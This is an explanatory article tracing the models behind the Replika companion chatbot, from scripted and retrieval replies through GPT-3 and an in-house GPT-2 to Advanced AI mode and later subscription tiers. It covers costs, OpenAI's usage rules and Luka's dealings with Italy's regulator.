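# Replika's language models, from GPT-3 to Advanced AI mode

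## What is Replika, and how did it use GPT-3?

Replika is a companion chatbot app in which the user creates an artificial friend with a name and an avatar and talks with it, mostly by text. Eugenia Kuyda, a Russian-born journalist, created the app at Luka, the San Francisco company she had co-founded, which released it in November 2017. The app is free, and a subscription adds options such as a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Replika had about two million users by January 2018 and, by Kuyda's count, more than 30 million by August 2024.

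The software that writes Replika's replies has changed several times. In 2020 it had several components, including GPT-3, a large language model from the AI company OpenAI, which wrote a minority of the replies. Luka stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021 and offered it again in 2023, the year it also launched a paid setting called Advanced AI mode. Many accounts merge these two periods, which wrongly suggests that Replika ran on GPT-3 throughout.

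### From task bots to a companion

Artem Rodichev, who led Luka's AI team, recalled in RE•WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?* that the company first built bots for restaurant tips, weather and games to find out where a conversational interface was useful. Then Roman Mazurenko, Kuyda's closest friend, died in a car accident in Moscow. The team trained a dialogue model on his chats with friends and opened the bot to the public. People who had never met Mazurenko held long, emotional conversations with it. Bots of the musician Prince and of three characters from the television series *Silicon Valley* had the same effect, and Rodichev says this is why Luka turned to emotional conversation.

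Kuyda told a second origin story in February 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. Her team was testing a simple assistant for a bank in small Russian towns, and a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and said no one talked to her that way. Kuyda concluded that the product depended on human vulnerability at least as much as on technology. On Conceivable with Noor, she made this a design rule, saying that a bot that listens needs less technology than one that talks. These are a founder's stories, but they fit how Luka built the early app, with very little free-running text generation.

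### Scripts, retrieval and CakeChat

People had written most of the first Replika's messages in advance. *Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, a slide deck by Luka's engineers from when the app had 1.4 million sign-ups, describes the design. The top level consisted of scenarios, which were scripts in the form of a branching graph. A scenario might ask how the user's day went and then follow one branch for a good day and another for a bad one. A matching model chose the branch by checking whether the user's message meant the same thing as a given text, so "pretty awful" could count as "bad". Classifiers detected emotion and negation, and other models recognised faces and pets in photographs.

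Where no script applied, a retrieval model could step in. Such a model composes nothing. It searches a stock of prepared replies, about 100,000 of them by Kuyda's estimate on The Cognitive Revolution, and returns the one that fits best. (The published transcript swaps the speakers' names from about the half-hour mark, so this and most of her later answers stand under the name of the host, Nathan Labenz.)

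The search works on vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for the meaning of a text. A neural network encoded the user's message as a vector *c* and each prepared reply as a vector *r*, and the system scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between them, which comes close to 1 when the vectors point the same way. To train the network, Luka showed it a message together with the reply that a person had really given (*r⁺*) and a wrong reply (*r⁻*). The usual training loss for such triples is

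max(0, *m* − cos(*c*, *r⁺*) + cos(*c*, *r⁻*)),

where *m* is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the right reply outscores the wrong one by at least *m*, and until then training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

This method favors text similar to the user's message, so early versions often echoed the user. Luka fixed this by including the user's message among the wrong replies. This change and the use of harder wrong replies together raised mean average precision, which measures how high the right replies rank, by 40 percent. Encoding recent chat history instead of only the last message also improved quality by 10 percent, as measured by users' reactions.

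Luka also had a model that wrote its own sentences. Its engineers published a version as *CakeChat* (2018), code that other developers could download. CakeChat is a sequence-to-sequence model: one part of the network reads the conversation and a second part writes an answer word by word. Luka trained it on about 50 million dialogues from Twitter and labelled every message with one of five emotions (neutral, joy, anger, sadness or fear), so that a developer could ask for a joyful or an angry reply to the same message. The model took in only the last three messages, each of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the two sample outputs in Luka's documentation, a greeting and a "how are you" produce "I'm fine!", and a question about going to the movies tomorrow produces "Of course!". Both replies are sensible but generic enough to suit many other conversations.

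Kuyda was harsher about this generation of models, saying on The Cognitive Revolution that they might as well have produced words at random. She said the early product was 90 percent scripts and retrieval and 10 percent generated text. The early slide deck, from years before Luka had a large language model, still gives an overall conversation quality of 85 percent "by users' likes". That figure is a poor baseline for the percentages Luka published later, because it comes from a different app with a different mix of messages. It does show that people could enjoy talking to Replika when a model generated very little of what it said.

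### What GPT-3 added

A language model in the modern sense does one thing: given some text, it computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply with tokens *w₁* to *wₙ* is therefore a product,

P(reply | prompt) = P(*w₁* | prompt) × P(*w₂* | prompt, *w₁*) × … × P(*wₙ* | prompt, *w₁*, …, *wₙ₋₁*).

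The prompt is the text the model starts from. The model computes the probabilities from its parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. GPT-3 has 175 billion, as Fortune (2020) reported when OpenAI put the model on the market. The largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion.

GPT-3's ability to carry on a conversation mattered more to Luka than its size. Rodichev had named data as the main obstacle to building a good conversational bot, since a small company has no messenger service where millions of friends chat. GPT-3 had already learned to converse, among other abilities, from an enormous quantity of general text.

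OpenAI had released GPT-2 for anyone to download, so Luka could run it on its own machines. But OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and sold access through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The customer sends a prompt and gets back a continuation, an interface VentureBeat described at its launch as "text in, text out."

*AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), a study of complaints in Replika's app-store reviews, reports that Replika used GPT-2 to generate replies from March 2020 and had early access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It credits both dates to a talk by Denis Fedorenko of Replika, whose published slides give only the year. OpenAI announced the API on June 11, and VentureBeat reported that day that Replika was among the companies that had already piloted it. Kuyda also recalled working with OpenAI before the launch, so Luka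 probably began experimenting with GPT-3 somewhat before June. The app was more than two years old by then.

### How a chat became a prompt

GPT-3 continues text. It has no separate input for a user's message and isn't built to answer one, whereas a dialogue system has to produce a response from a context. Denis Fedorenko explains in *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API", 2021) that Luka formatted the context as the beginning of a conversation transcript, so that GPT-3's continuation would serve as the response.

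Fedorenko's sample prompt opens with the sentence "The following is a dialog between two persons." The messages so far come next, each on its own line and labeled "Person A" or "Person B." The last line contains only the label "Person A:". GPT-3 continues the text from there, and the most natural continuation is Person A's next message.

Suppose Replika remarks that it is late, and the user replies that she has a job interview in the morning and cannot sleep.

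1. The software collects the recent messages, here two of them, and puts the opening sentence about a dialogue between two persons above them.
2. It labels Replika's remark "Person A" and the user's answer "Person B", and adds an empty "Person A:" at the bottom.
3. It sends the whole block through the API as a single piece of text.
4. GPT-3 computes probabilities for the first token after the colon. "What" or "Oh" might score well after a message about a sleepless night, and "Parliament" would score close to zero. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats the step until it has a line such as "What part of it worries you most?"
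5. The software cuts the text off there. Without a cut, the model would go on to write Person B's next message too, because that also continues the page.
6. The app strips off the label and has a reply that it can show to the user.

GPT-3 itself does not change in the process. The two labels and the opening sentence alone make a text predictor act as a chat partner, and the next request starts over with a new block of text. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes this kind of prompting as a way for developers to "program" the model with a few examples. It also limits the information the model has about the user. The prompt on Fedorenko's slide has no name for the chatbot, no personality and no facts from earlier weeks, so GPT-3 would have had only the last few messages to work from. The slide was a sample for an audience of engineers, and Luka's working prompts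 may well have been fuller.

### One reply in five

GPT-3 was one of several models that proposed replies to each message. Another model then compared the best candidates and chose one. Kuyda described this system in September 2020 in the *Eugenia Kuyda* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, and said that "one out of five" of Replika's responses came from GPT-3 at that time.

Kuyda's figure of one reply in five is the best available evidence of how much Replika used GPT-3. It covers only one moment, about three months after the API's launch, and it depended on the ranking, so it could have changed from month to month. The other four in five replies came from Luka's other sources, which Kuyda listed in the order Luka had adopted them: scripts, retrieval models that improved greatly with the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models), and GPT-2. By September 2020, she said, the generative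 models were almost as good as retrieval, and Luka's writers could no longer match the models with scripted lines.

She also reported that after Luka added GPT-3, the share of conversations that made people feel better, its main metric at the time, rose by three or four percentage points. She did not give the starting level or explain how the comparison was made, but according to Luka's early slides, the company ran A/B tests for any change to a model, giving some users the new version and others the old. If the figure is accurate, the effect is fairly large for a model that wrote a fifth of the replies. The metric is based on how users felt after a conversation, so it differs from the upvote share that Luka relied on a year later, which is the proportion of rated messages with a thumbs up.

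Replika kept using its older methods. In *Creating a safe Replika experience*, a ChatGPT-era post on the company's blog, the Replika team explained that it still answered messages about self-harm from a curated set of prepared replies, because a generated reply might go wrong.

### Did Luka fine-tune GPT-3?

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on chosen examples. According to Luka's instructions for CakeChat, training from scratch allows any design but takes at least 50 megabytes of text and days of computing, while fine-tuning starts from a trained model and keeps its design. The set of examples can be small. For one later safety update, the Replika team fine-tuned its own model on several hundred sample answers and found that its replies became safer, at least in short exchanges.

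The sources seem to disagree about whether Replika used a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote in 2023 that Replika had used "a fine-tuned variant of GPT-3" through OpenAI's API. Fedorenko shows only prompting, and he lists the lack of direct access to the model for experiments as a drawback.

Kuyda's account from 2020 settles most of this. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Luka had tried GPT-3 first without fine-tuning and then with fine-tuning on its own data, and had worked closely with OpenAI to optimise the model for some of its datasets. When Fridman asked whether fine-tuning had helped, she said the model "wasn't as good" without it. She disclaims technical expertise, but she was speaking while the system was running, and a chief executive would know whether her company had supplied training data to OpenAI.

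Fedorenko's slides don't rule this out. A fine-tuned model still needs a prompt, and OpenAI could have trained a version on Luka's conversations without sharing the parameters, which would be consistent with his account of the engineers' lack of direct access. Luka most likely used both fine-tuning and prompting. It is unclear whether every GPT-3 reply that users saw in 2020 came from a fine-tuned version, and for how many months that year one was in use. This matters when comparing GPT-3 with Luka's later in-house model, because a version trained on Replika's own conversations would have been harder to beat than the standard one.

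## Why did Luka leave GPT-3, and was its own model better?

Replika stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021, according to a Reddit comment by Kuyda that Namvarpour and colleagues cite. The date is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence. Kuyda still described GPT-3 as part of the system in September 2020, and in 2021 Fedorenko gave a talk on how Luka had replaced it. The AI consultant Alan D. Thompson noted in *Replika* that by February 2022 the app was using a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, less than 1 percent of GPT-3's size.

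That is a steep drop in size for a company that sells conversation. Fedorenko maintains that the replies got better anyway.

### Price, access and terms of use

Fedorenko acknowledges that the API gave Luka excellent replies and that OpenAI did the work of running the model. He then lists three drawbacks, without ranking them: Luka had to pay, its engineers couldn't access the model directly for experiments, and the company had to comply with OpenAI's terms of use.

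Chat was an expensive way to use GPT-3. Jason Rohrer, a game designer who built the GPT-3 chatbot service Project December in 2020, explained why in an interview on the podcast CodeNewbie. OpenAI charged for the words in the prompt as well as the words GPT-3 wrote. A chatbot has to send the conversation so far with every request, so the developer pays for the same messages repeatedly to get a sentence or two back. If the chatbot always sends the full history, the bill grows roughly with the square of the chat's length. Sending only the last few messages is cheaper, but the chatbot forgets sooner.

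Rohrer recalled a price of about 6 cents per thousand words, or 0.6 cents for a request totaling 100 words. Fedorenko puts Replika's traffic at more than 10 million messages a day. If a fifth of them needed such a request, Luka would have paid $12,000 a day, or over $4 million a year. This estimate is rough because Luka may have had a better price as an early partner. It may also have paid for many replies that no user saw, since GPT-3 had to write a candidate before the ranking model could reject it. For comparison, Kuyda said in 2023 that Luka had raised $11 million in total.

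The lack of access mattered because Luka wanted to use people's reactions to replies as training data for the next version of its model, a process Kuyda called a "training loop" on The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI did offer fine-tuning, but she said that using a fine-tuned model cost about ten times as much as using the standard one, at 2023 prices. Luka gave similar reasons publicly. The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings* reports that the company wanted to introduce new features faster and to control the model better.

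### How much did OpenAI's rules matter?

Fedorenko doesn't say which of the terms of use bothered Luka, but OpenAI's guidelines for developers treated companionship as a risky use of GPT-3. One developer quoted the relevant passage in *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they were not companions and kept to a few fixed topics. Friendship bots with open-ended topics faced a "very high bar", and OpenAI did not allow flirtatious, romantic or sexual chatbots at all. OpenAI's staff replied more bluntly in the thread that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case".

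Replika was an open-ended friendship bot, and some users treated it as a romantic partner. Under OpenAI's written rules, it would have needed an exception. It may well have had one, since Luka had piloted OpenAI's API and the two companies had worked together on the model.

It is unclear whether these rules already applied in 2020. They appear in the forum thread as the "Use Case Guidelines", a title that OpenAI dropped on 15 November 2021, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. The passage is probably older than that, but OpenAI could have written it after Luka left. The rules certainly changed over time. In another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that a change had made his company's app inadmissible halfway through development. A reply listed the dangers OpenAI had in mind, including false medical information and chatbot responses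 that encourage self-harm. Both are real concerns for an app with many lonely users. Someone else's comment objected that none of these dangers explained the ban on romance, and attributed the ban to fear of bad publicity.

Many accounts of the switch focus on sex. The Decoder infers that OpenAI's restrictions on sexual content could have been another reason for the switch. Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence*, an anonymous timeline entry, presents the same explanation as fact. Neither Fedorenko's list nor the reasons The Decoder attributes to Luka mention sexual content.

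The dates also weaken this explanation. On 18 November 2021, about ten months after Replika's switch, OpenAI (2021) announced a ban on adult content, meaning content "meant to arouse sexual excitement". It had added the content guidelines to its rules only three days earlier. The ban on romantic chatbots is a better explanation if OpenAI was already applying it in 2020.

In February 2023, Nathan Labenz asked Kuyda on The Cognitive Revolution whether Apple, Google or OpenAI held Replika to narrower rules than she would choose. She answered that Replika relied mostly on its own models, partly because an API provider's "rules can change any day", and that Luka wanted to set its own guardrails. She also doubted that any large company would ever approve of a romantic relationship with its AI.

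In the same answer she said that Luka's safety filters were stricter than OpenAI's and let fewer responses through. She was describing early 2023, when Luka was restricting erotic roleplay, and about a week later she acknowledged that the app had previously given users access to unfiltered models. If Luka's filters had been stricter than OpenAI's in 2020, OpenAI's limits would hardly have troubled the company. Her statement that "no one pressured us" is also about the 2023 restrictions, not the earlier change of model.

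OpenAI enforced its rules against one companion chatbot, Rohrer's Project December. The San Francisco Chronicle's *The Jessica Simulation* reported that he opened the service in the summer of 2020 with a borrowed login for the GPT-3 beta. Customers could talk to a friendly companion named Samantha or write their own character, and one man used it to simulate his dead fiancée. After the Chronicle published that man's story in July 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI worried that people could make racist or overtly sexual bots, and it set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI began to cut him off. NDTV (2021) quotes his 11 September post, in which he told anyone planning to use the GPT-3 API to "STOP NOW."

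Luka was in a stronger position than Rohrer, who had never had OpenAI's approval and let customers create any character they liked. OpenAI acted against him about eight months after Replika had moved off GPT-3, so his case cannot have influenced Luka's decision. Still, it shows that a companion app could lose its language model at short notice. OpenAI later relaxed its controls, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. A few months later Luka was offering GPT-3 again. Cost and control are enough to explain why Luka left, and OpenAI's rules probably gave it another reason.

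### Building a replacement from GPT-2

According to Fedorenko, Luka needed a new model that it could train in a reasonable time on limited hardware, that was at least as good as the API, and that could handle Replika's traffic.

His team started from GPT-2 and fine-tuned it on dialogues from Twitter with training settings taken from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. GPT-2 had already learned to write English from web pages, so the fine-tuning mainly had to teach it how people answer each other. For each real reply of *n* tokens, training of this kind reduces the loss

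*L* = −log P(reply | context),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the words the person really wrote.

The team first tested each model offline by measuring its perplexity on such replies. Perplexity is exp(*L*/*n*), which can be interpreted as the average number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A lower perplexity means the model gave the reply's tokens higher probabilities on average.

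Perplexity takes little compute to measure and needs no users, but it is a crude test of conversation. There are many good replies to "I can't sleep", and perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the one that somebody on Twitter wrote. Luka therefore also tried the models in the app and compared their upvote shares.

The team tested GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, then 345 million, then 774 million. Fedorenko said of these tests that quality does not always grow linearly with size.

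Luka next improved its 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model by training it on GPT-3 replies that users had upvoted. It had kept the replies it received through the API, along with users' reactions to them. Part of the in-house model's skill therefore came from the model it replaced.

OpenAI's later terms restrict this kind of training. In the March 2023 version, OpenAI (2023) forbids customers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The August 2023 *Business terms* (2023) keep the ban but permit customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models and to build, but not distribute, models that classify or organise data. Luka's chatbot model would fit neither exception. It is debatable whether the model competed with OpenAI. Kuyda says that Luka does not try to compete, but the model replaced a service that Luka had been buying. Both sets of terms date from 2023, so they don't show what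 Luka had agreed to in 2020.

Luka then repeated the upvote training with the largest GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, which required graphics processors with at least 32 gigabytes of memory. A common training method stores four numbers for every parameter (its value, the direction in which to change it and two running averages). At four bytes per number, a model this size needs roughly 24 gigabytes before it has processed any text. The engineers used software that splits this load among several processors. To save money, they also adapted the training to run on discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Fedorenko warns other developers against combining the splitting tools with PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, because the two were unstable together.

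Luka now had to run the model as well. The system had to handle 200 requests a second and write 10 candidate replies to each. With a limit of 100 tokens per reply, that is up to 200,000 tokens a second. A model of this type performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model would need up to 600 trillion operations a second. A model of GPT-3's size would need about 117 times as many.

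Luka brought the load down in several ways:

- It stored numbers at half the usual precision and merged steps of the calculation.
- It grouped requests that arrived close together and processed them as a batch.
- It saved intermediate results from earlier tokens, so that the model did not have to work through the whole text again for each new one.
- It capped the input as well as the output, since 100 tokens were "enough" in Fedorenko's view.
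- It varied the number of candidate replies with the load.

The last two affected the conversation itself. One hundred tokens are about 75 words of English, so the model received very little of what the user had told it. If Luka generated fewer candidate replies when the app was busy, the ranking model had fewer to choose from.

### Did the small model beat GPT-3?

Fedorenko concludes that Luka's own dialogue model surpassed the OpenAI API in quality. His evidence is the upvote share, and one major strength of this measure is that real users voted during their own conversations. Luka also had a strong reason to care about the result, because it would have lost subscribers with a worse chatbot.

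But Luka trained its model to write replies that users would upvote, then judged it by its share of upvotes. GPT-3 was trained more broadly, to continue any text. A higher upvote share shows that Luka's tuning worked, but not whether the replies were more truthful, consistent or helpful over a month of conversation. Replika's team later conceded in a post on safety that upvotes can lead a model to put likability ahead of accuracy.

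The comparison may also have been uneven. Every GPT-2 model in Fedorenko's tests was fine-tuned. If the "OpenAI" entry in his charts stands for GPT-3 with only a prompt, Luka's own model outperformed a weaker version of GPT-3 than the fine-tuned one Luka had also used.

Rohrer's experience suggests that the tuning made the difference, because without it the larger model seems to have been the better companion. He worked with prompts alone, and the San Francisco Chronicle reported that the conversations grew deeper when he moved his bots from GPT-2 to GPT-3. After OpenAI cut him off, Samantha had to run on what Futurism called weaker and less convincing text algorithms.

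The number of candidates may have helped Luka's model as well. If each candidate has a probability *p* of being good, and the ranking model always recognises a good one, the chance of a good reply from *k* candidates is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A weak model with *p* = 0.3 and ten attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time, while a strong model with *p* = 0.6 and two attempts would succeed 84 percent of the time. The real advantage would be smaller, because ranking models make mistakes and a model's candidates tend to resemble one another. But extra attempts are cheap on a small in-house model and expensive through an API. Fedorenko does not specify how many candidates Luka requested from GPT-3.

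Time.Graphics reports that Replika's positive ratings rose from 71 percent in early 2021 to 85 percent later that year, and attributes the rise to GPT-3. Replika had already dropped GPT-3 by then, so any rise in those months would have come from Luka's own models. The figures are doubtful, though, because both also appear as marks on the axes of Fedorenko's charts, and someone may have mistaken them for results.

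Thompson asserts that an effective and informed conversation takes at least 100 billion parameters, which would rule out Luka's model. But according to TBPN Digest's *Eugenia Kuyda on Replika's 12-year journey, the loneliness epidemic* (2025), a summary of an interview, Kuyda regards Google's Meena, with a few billion parameters, as the first model to hold a coherent conversation. The two views are compatible if Thompson's threshold applies only to informed conversation. A companion needs much less knowledge to answer a remark about a bad day than to discuss history, and Replika's users mostly wanted the first kind of conversation.

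Luka's claim is believable for short, friendly exchanges, where a thumbs up is a fair sign of a good reply. Even Kuyda did not treat the small model as better in general. In February 2023 she said on The Cognitive Revolution that Luka had long been unable to afford a much larger model and had "squeezed everything" it could from the one it had. She was about to replace it with bigger models that could take in more of the conversation.

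## What was Advanced AI mode, and which models answered in it?

Advanced AI mode let paying users send a limited number of messages to a larger language model than the one behind ordinary Replika chat. Luka introduced it in the Replika blog post *Introducing Advanced AI mode*, without naming the model. Kuyda had said in February 2023 that Luka was offering GPT-3 again, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the mode used GPT-3.

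### How the mode worked

Users turned the mode on with a toggle in the upper right corner of the chat window. The subscription included a pack of "advanced messages", and a counter next to the toggle showed how many were left. A golden rim set advanced replies apart from the regular chat. Users could use all the messages at once or save them for occasions that called for "the best possible answer", and could buy more later. Luka's post doesn't give the size of the pack or the price of extra messages.

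Luka promised better replies and a better memory. It attributed both to a model with "dozens of billions of parameters" that could process much longer contexts. Its 2021 in-house model had used about 100 tokens of context.

Replies were also going to get longer. Kuyda said on The Cognitive Revolution that Luka had trained the old model a little too much on feedback from users, who tend to like "shorter, sweeter messages". The new models would write more than that but less than ChatGPT, which she said gives a bored user 50 ideas for things to do.

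The blog post has no date. Time.Graphics' *Memory Updates and Personality Settings*, another anonymous timeline entry, puts the launch in "early 2023", and Kuyda's two interviews on The Cognitive Revolution narrow this down. In the first, Labenz mentioned the first 48 hours of Microsoft's new Bing, which came out on 7 February. Luka was then testing a GPT-3 toggle with new users and planned to give it to everyone in a week or two. In the second, a week later, Kuyda said "we're building advanced AI functionality". The mode therefore probably launched in late February or March 2023.

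In March 2023 a Replika subscription cost $69.99 a year, according to Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023). The subscription included voice calls and the option of a romantic relationship. Luka counted 250,000 paying subscribers among two million users.

### The return of GPT-3

The toggle was part of a larger plan, which Kuyda set out in the first of the two interviews. Free users would move to a model with 6 billion parameters and then to one with 20 billion, while paying subscribers would move to one with 175 billion. When Labenz connected the last figure with OpenAI, Kuyda confirmed that Luka had started by letting users switch between GPT-3 and its own model.

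The two smaller models were existing ones that Luka had fine-tuned on its own conversations. Kuyda did not name them, but their sizes match GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which the research group EleutherAI had published for anyone to download. Luka was training models of similar sizes from scratch to replace them and planned to train a larger one that year. Kuyda said the team wanted to learn from fine-tuning other people's models first, to avoid mistakes when training its own.

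Labenz had also asked his own Replika whether OpenAI powered it, and the chatbot answered yes. That answer is poor evidence, because a language model cannot inspect the system it runs in and will produce a plausible reply whether or not it is true.

Kuyda's description and Luka's announcement both include a toggle, a larger model and a longer context. But Kuyda spoke of moving all paying subscribers to the largest model, whereas Luka offered them a fixed number of messages in the announcement.

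The sizes don't match either. GPT-3's largest version has 175 billion parameters and the next largest has 13 billion, so "dozens of billions" fits neither. The phrase would fit the 20-billion-parameter model that Luka had intended for free users, or some other model of intermediate size. Luka may well have changed models between the February test and the announcement, since a company selling a premium feature has little reason to understate its model's size, but it may also just have been careless with the number.

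GPT-3 was the larger option in that test. It may also have answered in the mode that followed, but this is unconfirmed. The date when Luka stopped offering GPT-3 is also unconfirmed, but it was no later than 4 January 2024, when OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. Even in February 2023, GPT-3 handled only a minority of Replika's conversations, since Kuyda described other companies' models as "always a smaller chunk".

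### Why Luka counted the messages

To generate a reply, a server has to hold all of the model's parameters in memory. At half precision, which Luka was already using in 2021, each parameter takes two bytes, so every billion parameters take two gigabytes.

| Parameters | Place in Luka's line-up | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | In-house GPT-2 model of 2021 | 3 GB |
| 6 billion | Interim model for free users | 12 GB |
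| 20 billion | Planned model for free users | 40 GB |
| 175 billion | Planned size for subscribers | 350 GB |

The most capable graphics processors in common use in early 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory. The 20-billion-parameter model fits on one with memory left over, while a 175-billion-parameter model needs at least five.

A longer context adds to the load, because the server also has to hold the intermediate results it saves for each token. In models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 type, at half precision, these results take up

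2 × *L* × *d* × 2 bytes per token,

where *L* is the number of layers in the network and *d* is the length of the vectors that pass between them. The first 2 is there because each layer saves two such vectors, and the last is the two bytes per number. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, so 100 tokens need about 31 megabytes. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers. Its full context of 2,048 tokens needs almost 10 gigabytes, and that is for a single conversation.

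While OpenAI ran the model, Luka paid for this hardware indirectly, through API fees. Kuyda said active Replika users averaged 100 messages a day. Sending each message to GPT-3 with 1,000 words of context, at the 6 cents per thousand words Rohrer remembered from 2020, would have cost Luka $6 a day per user. A subscription brought in 19 cents a day. Even at a tenth of the 2020 price, the cost would have been about three times the revenue. Luka could offer a large model with a long context at that subscription price only if people used it sparingly.

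### From one large model to a mix

Kuyda returned to The Cognitive Revolution in early 2024 for the episode *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*. She said that Replika now used "a mix of models" and chose between them according to the type of message. A small, heavily fine-tuned model could handle small talk. A message in a rare language went to a better model, and a question about current events set off a web search. She considered it overkill to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to say "hey, how are you?", but she did not say whether Replika used it for anything else.

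Other models ran in the background to extract memories from the conversation, summarise it, and detect emotions so the avatar could show the right animation. By this time, the size of the model that wrote a reply could depend on the message as well as on what the user had paid for.

Kuyda had also changed her mind about training models from scratch, which she had presented in 2023 as Luka's next step. In 2024 she said the discussion about pretraining your own model was "really gone", because most companies could get models of the same high quality and the only question was price. Luka does not seem to have released the larger model of its own that she had planned.

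According to TBPN Digest, she told the technology talk show TBPN on 15 May 2025 that closed models such as GPT and Claude were largely unusable for Replika's core product, and she credited open models, above all Llama, which Meta publishes for other companies to download and run. The digest paraphrases her, so she may have made these claims more or less strongly. MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026) reports that she had stepped down as Replika's chief executive a few months before the interview to found another company, Wabi.

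She objected to closed models because they had gone through too much reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. She thought this made them sound nothing like a person in conversation. Her own words in the 2024 interview support this part of the digest. She complained that most of the best new models had become the same overly polite assistant, always asking "how can I help you?" This is compatible with her offering GPT-3 in 2023, because the original GPT-3 had no such training.

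Her remarks about Llama are harder to confirm. According to the digest, investors also urged her in late 2022 to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products can build on), and she resisted because she expected such models to become a commodity. She did make that prediction on The Cognitive Revolution in February 2023, but in the same interview she described plans to train larger models at Luka, so her strategy was less settled at the time than the 2025 account suggests.

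Llama is also unlikely to have been the model behind Advanced AI mode at launch. Meta released the first version in late February 2023 under a research-only license. Companies could not use Llama commercially until Llama 2 came out in July, so any change it brought to Replika probably came after the mode had started.

### What Luka told the Italian regulator

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had access to Luka's own answers about its technology, but its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes Replika only in general terms, as a large language model system that improves through interaction with users. The decision also assesses the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, when the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, which was before Advanced AI mode launched.

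The decision summarises a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka wrote that it had designed proprietary AI models to answer users, and that it shared conversations with no third parties except essential service providers. If GPT-3 was still an option then, OpenAI would have had to count as one of those providers.

In a letter of 8 May, Luka explained how it fine-tuned its model. It collected users' reactions to messages ("like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive") and their ratings of whole conversations ("happy", "neutral" or "sad"). It added snippets of conversation for context, removed names and other identifiers, and shuffled the snippets. This feedback was broader than the upvotes Luka had used in 2021, because users could mark a message as funny or meaningless as well as good or bad. Luka did not say in the letter which model it trained this way.

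When the authority announced a €5 million fine in Garante's *AI* (2025), it also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. More details may emerge from that investigation.

### The arrangement in late 2026

Luka built at least one other feature on Advanced AI mode. Ask Replika, which Replika announced as part of its Pro subscription, offered dozens of ready-made prompts that ran in the mode. The prompts covered seven categories, from well-being to productivity, and included requests for wedding toasts, trip plans and an explanation of string theory for a five-year-old. A larger model's wider knowledge helps more with these general-assistant tasks than with a chat about someone's day.

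By 2026 Luka was selling better models by subscription tier. Replika advertised an annual plan called Ultra with "smarter, more context-aware replies" and did not mention a message counter. It told customers to check their subscription in the settings, where the app shows "either Pro or Ultra as the active model". Replika's August 2026 list of Pro features did not include Advanced AI mode.

The tiers may have changed again since then. *Replika AI Companion*, a directory listing checked on 3 December 2026, lists a Plus plan at $79.99 a year and a Max plan at $89.99. Plus includes unlimited chat, and Max adds more call time and selfies. The free plan covers around 100 messages, so the message limit now applies to people who don't pay.

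The toggle has probably disappeared. A guide for families on Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, still described Advanced AI mode as a paid feature in August 2026, but the guide may be out of date.

Replika's models are only partly in-house today. In September 2026 Replika described its system as a combination of "our own and third party Large Language Models" and scripted dialogue. In Replika's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in October 2026, Luka states that it sends conversation data to outside providers whose models generate replies, so "third party" does not refer only to downloaded models, such as Llama, that Luka runs itself. The providers are not allowed to train their models on the data. Luka also rents graphics processors, which suggests that it still runs some models itself.

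One of those may be a small model from 2020. Replika was still running it in August 2025 for users who refused to move to a newer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash, AI psychosis* (2025). Luka's privacy policy names its advertising partners, analytics provider and age-verification company, but not the outside companies whose models write Replika's replies.

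## Did users find the larger models better companions?

Replika's own models were far smaller than the 100 billion parameters that Thompson considered the minimum for an effective conversation. But in February 2023, while Luka was preparing to move its users to larger models, Kuyda said on The Cognitive Revolution that success was "not that much about who has the best model" and depended more on understanding users and conversation. She complained that developers tested dialogue models for correct, specific and relevant replies, while people valued conversations that made them feel heard, inspired or less lonely.

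Her view suited a company that had long been unable to afford the largest models, but she had some evidence for it. She described a newly finished Stanford study of about 1,000 users, in which about 30 had turned to Replika when they felt suicidal and found that it helped. These users had used Replika before the 2023 upgrade, so their answers can't show whether a larger model would have helped more of them.

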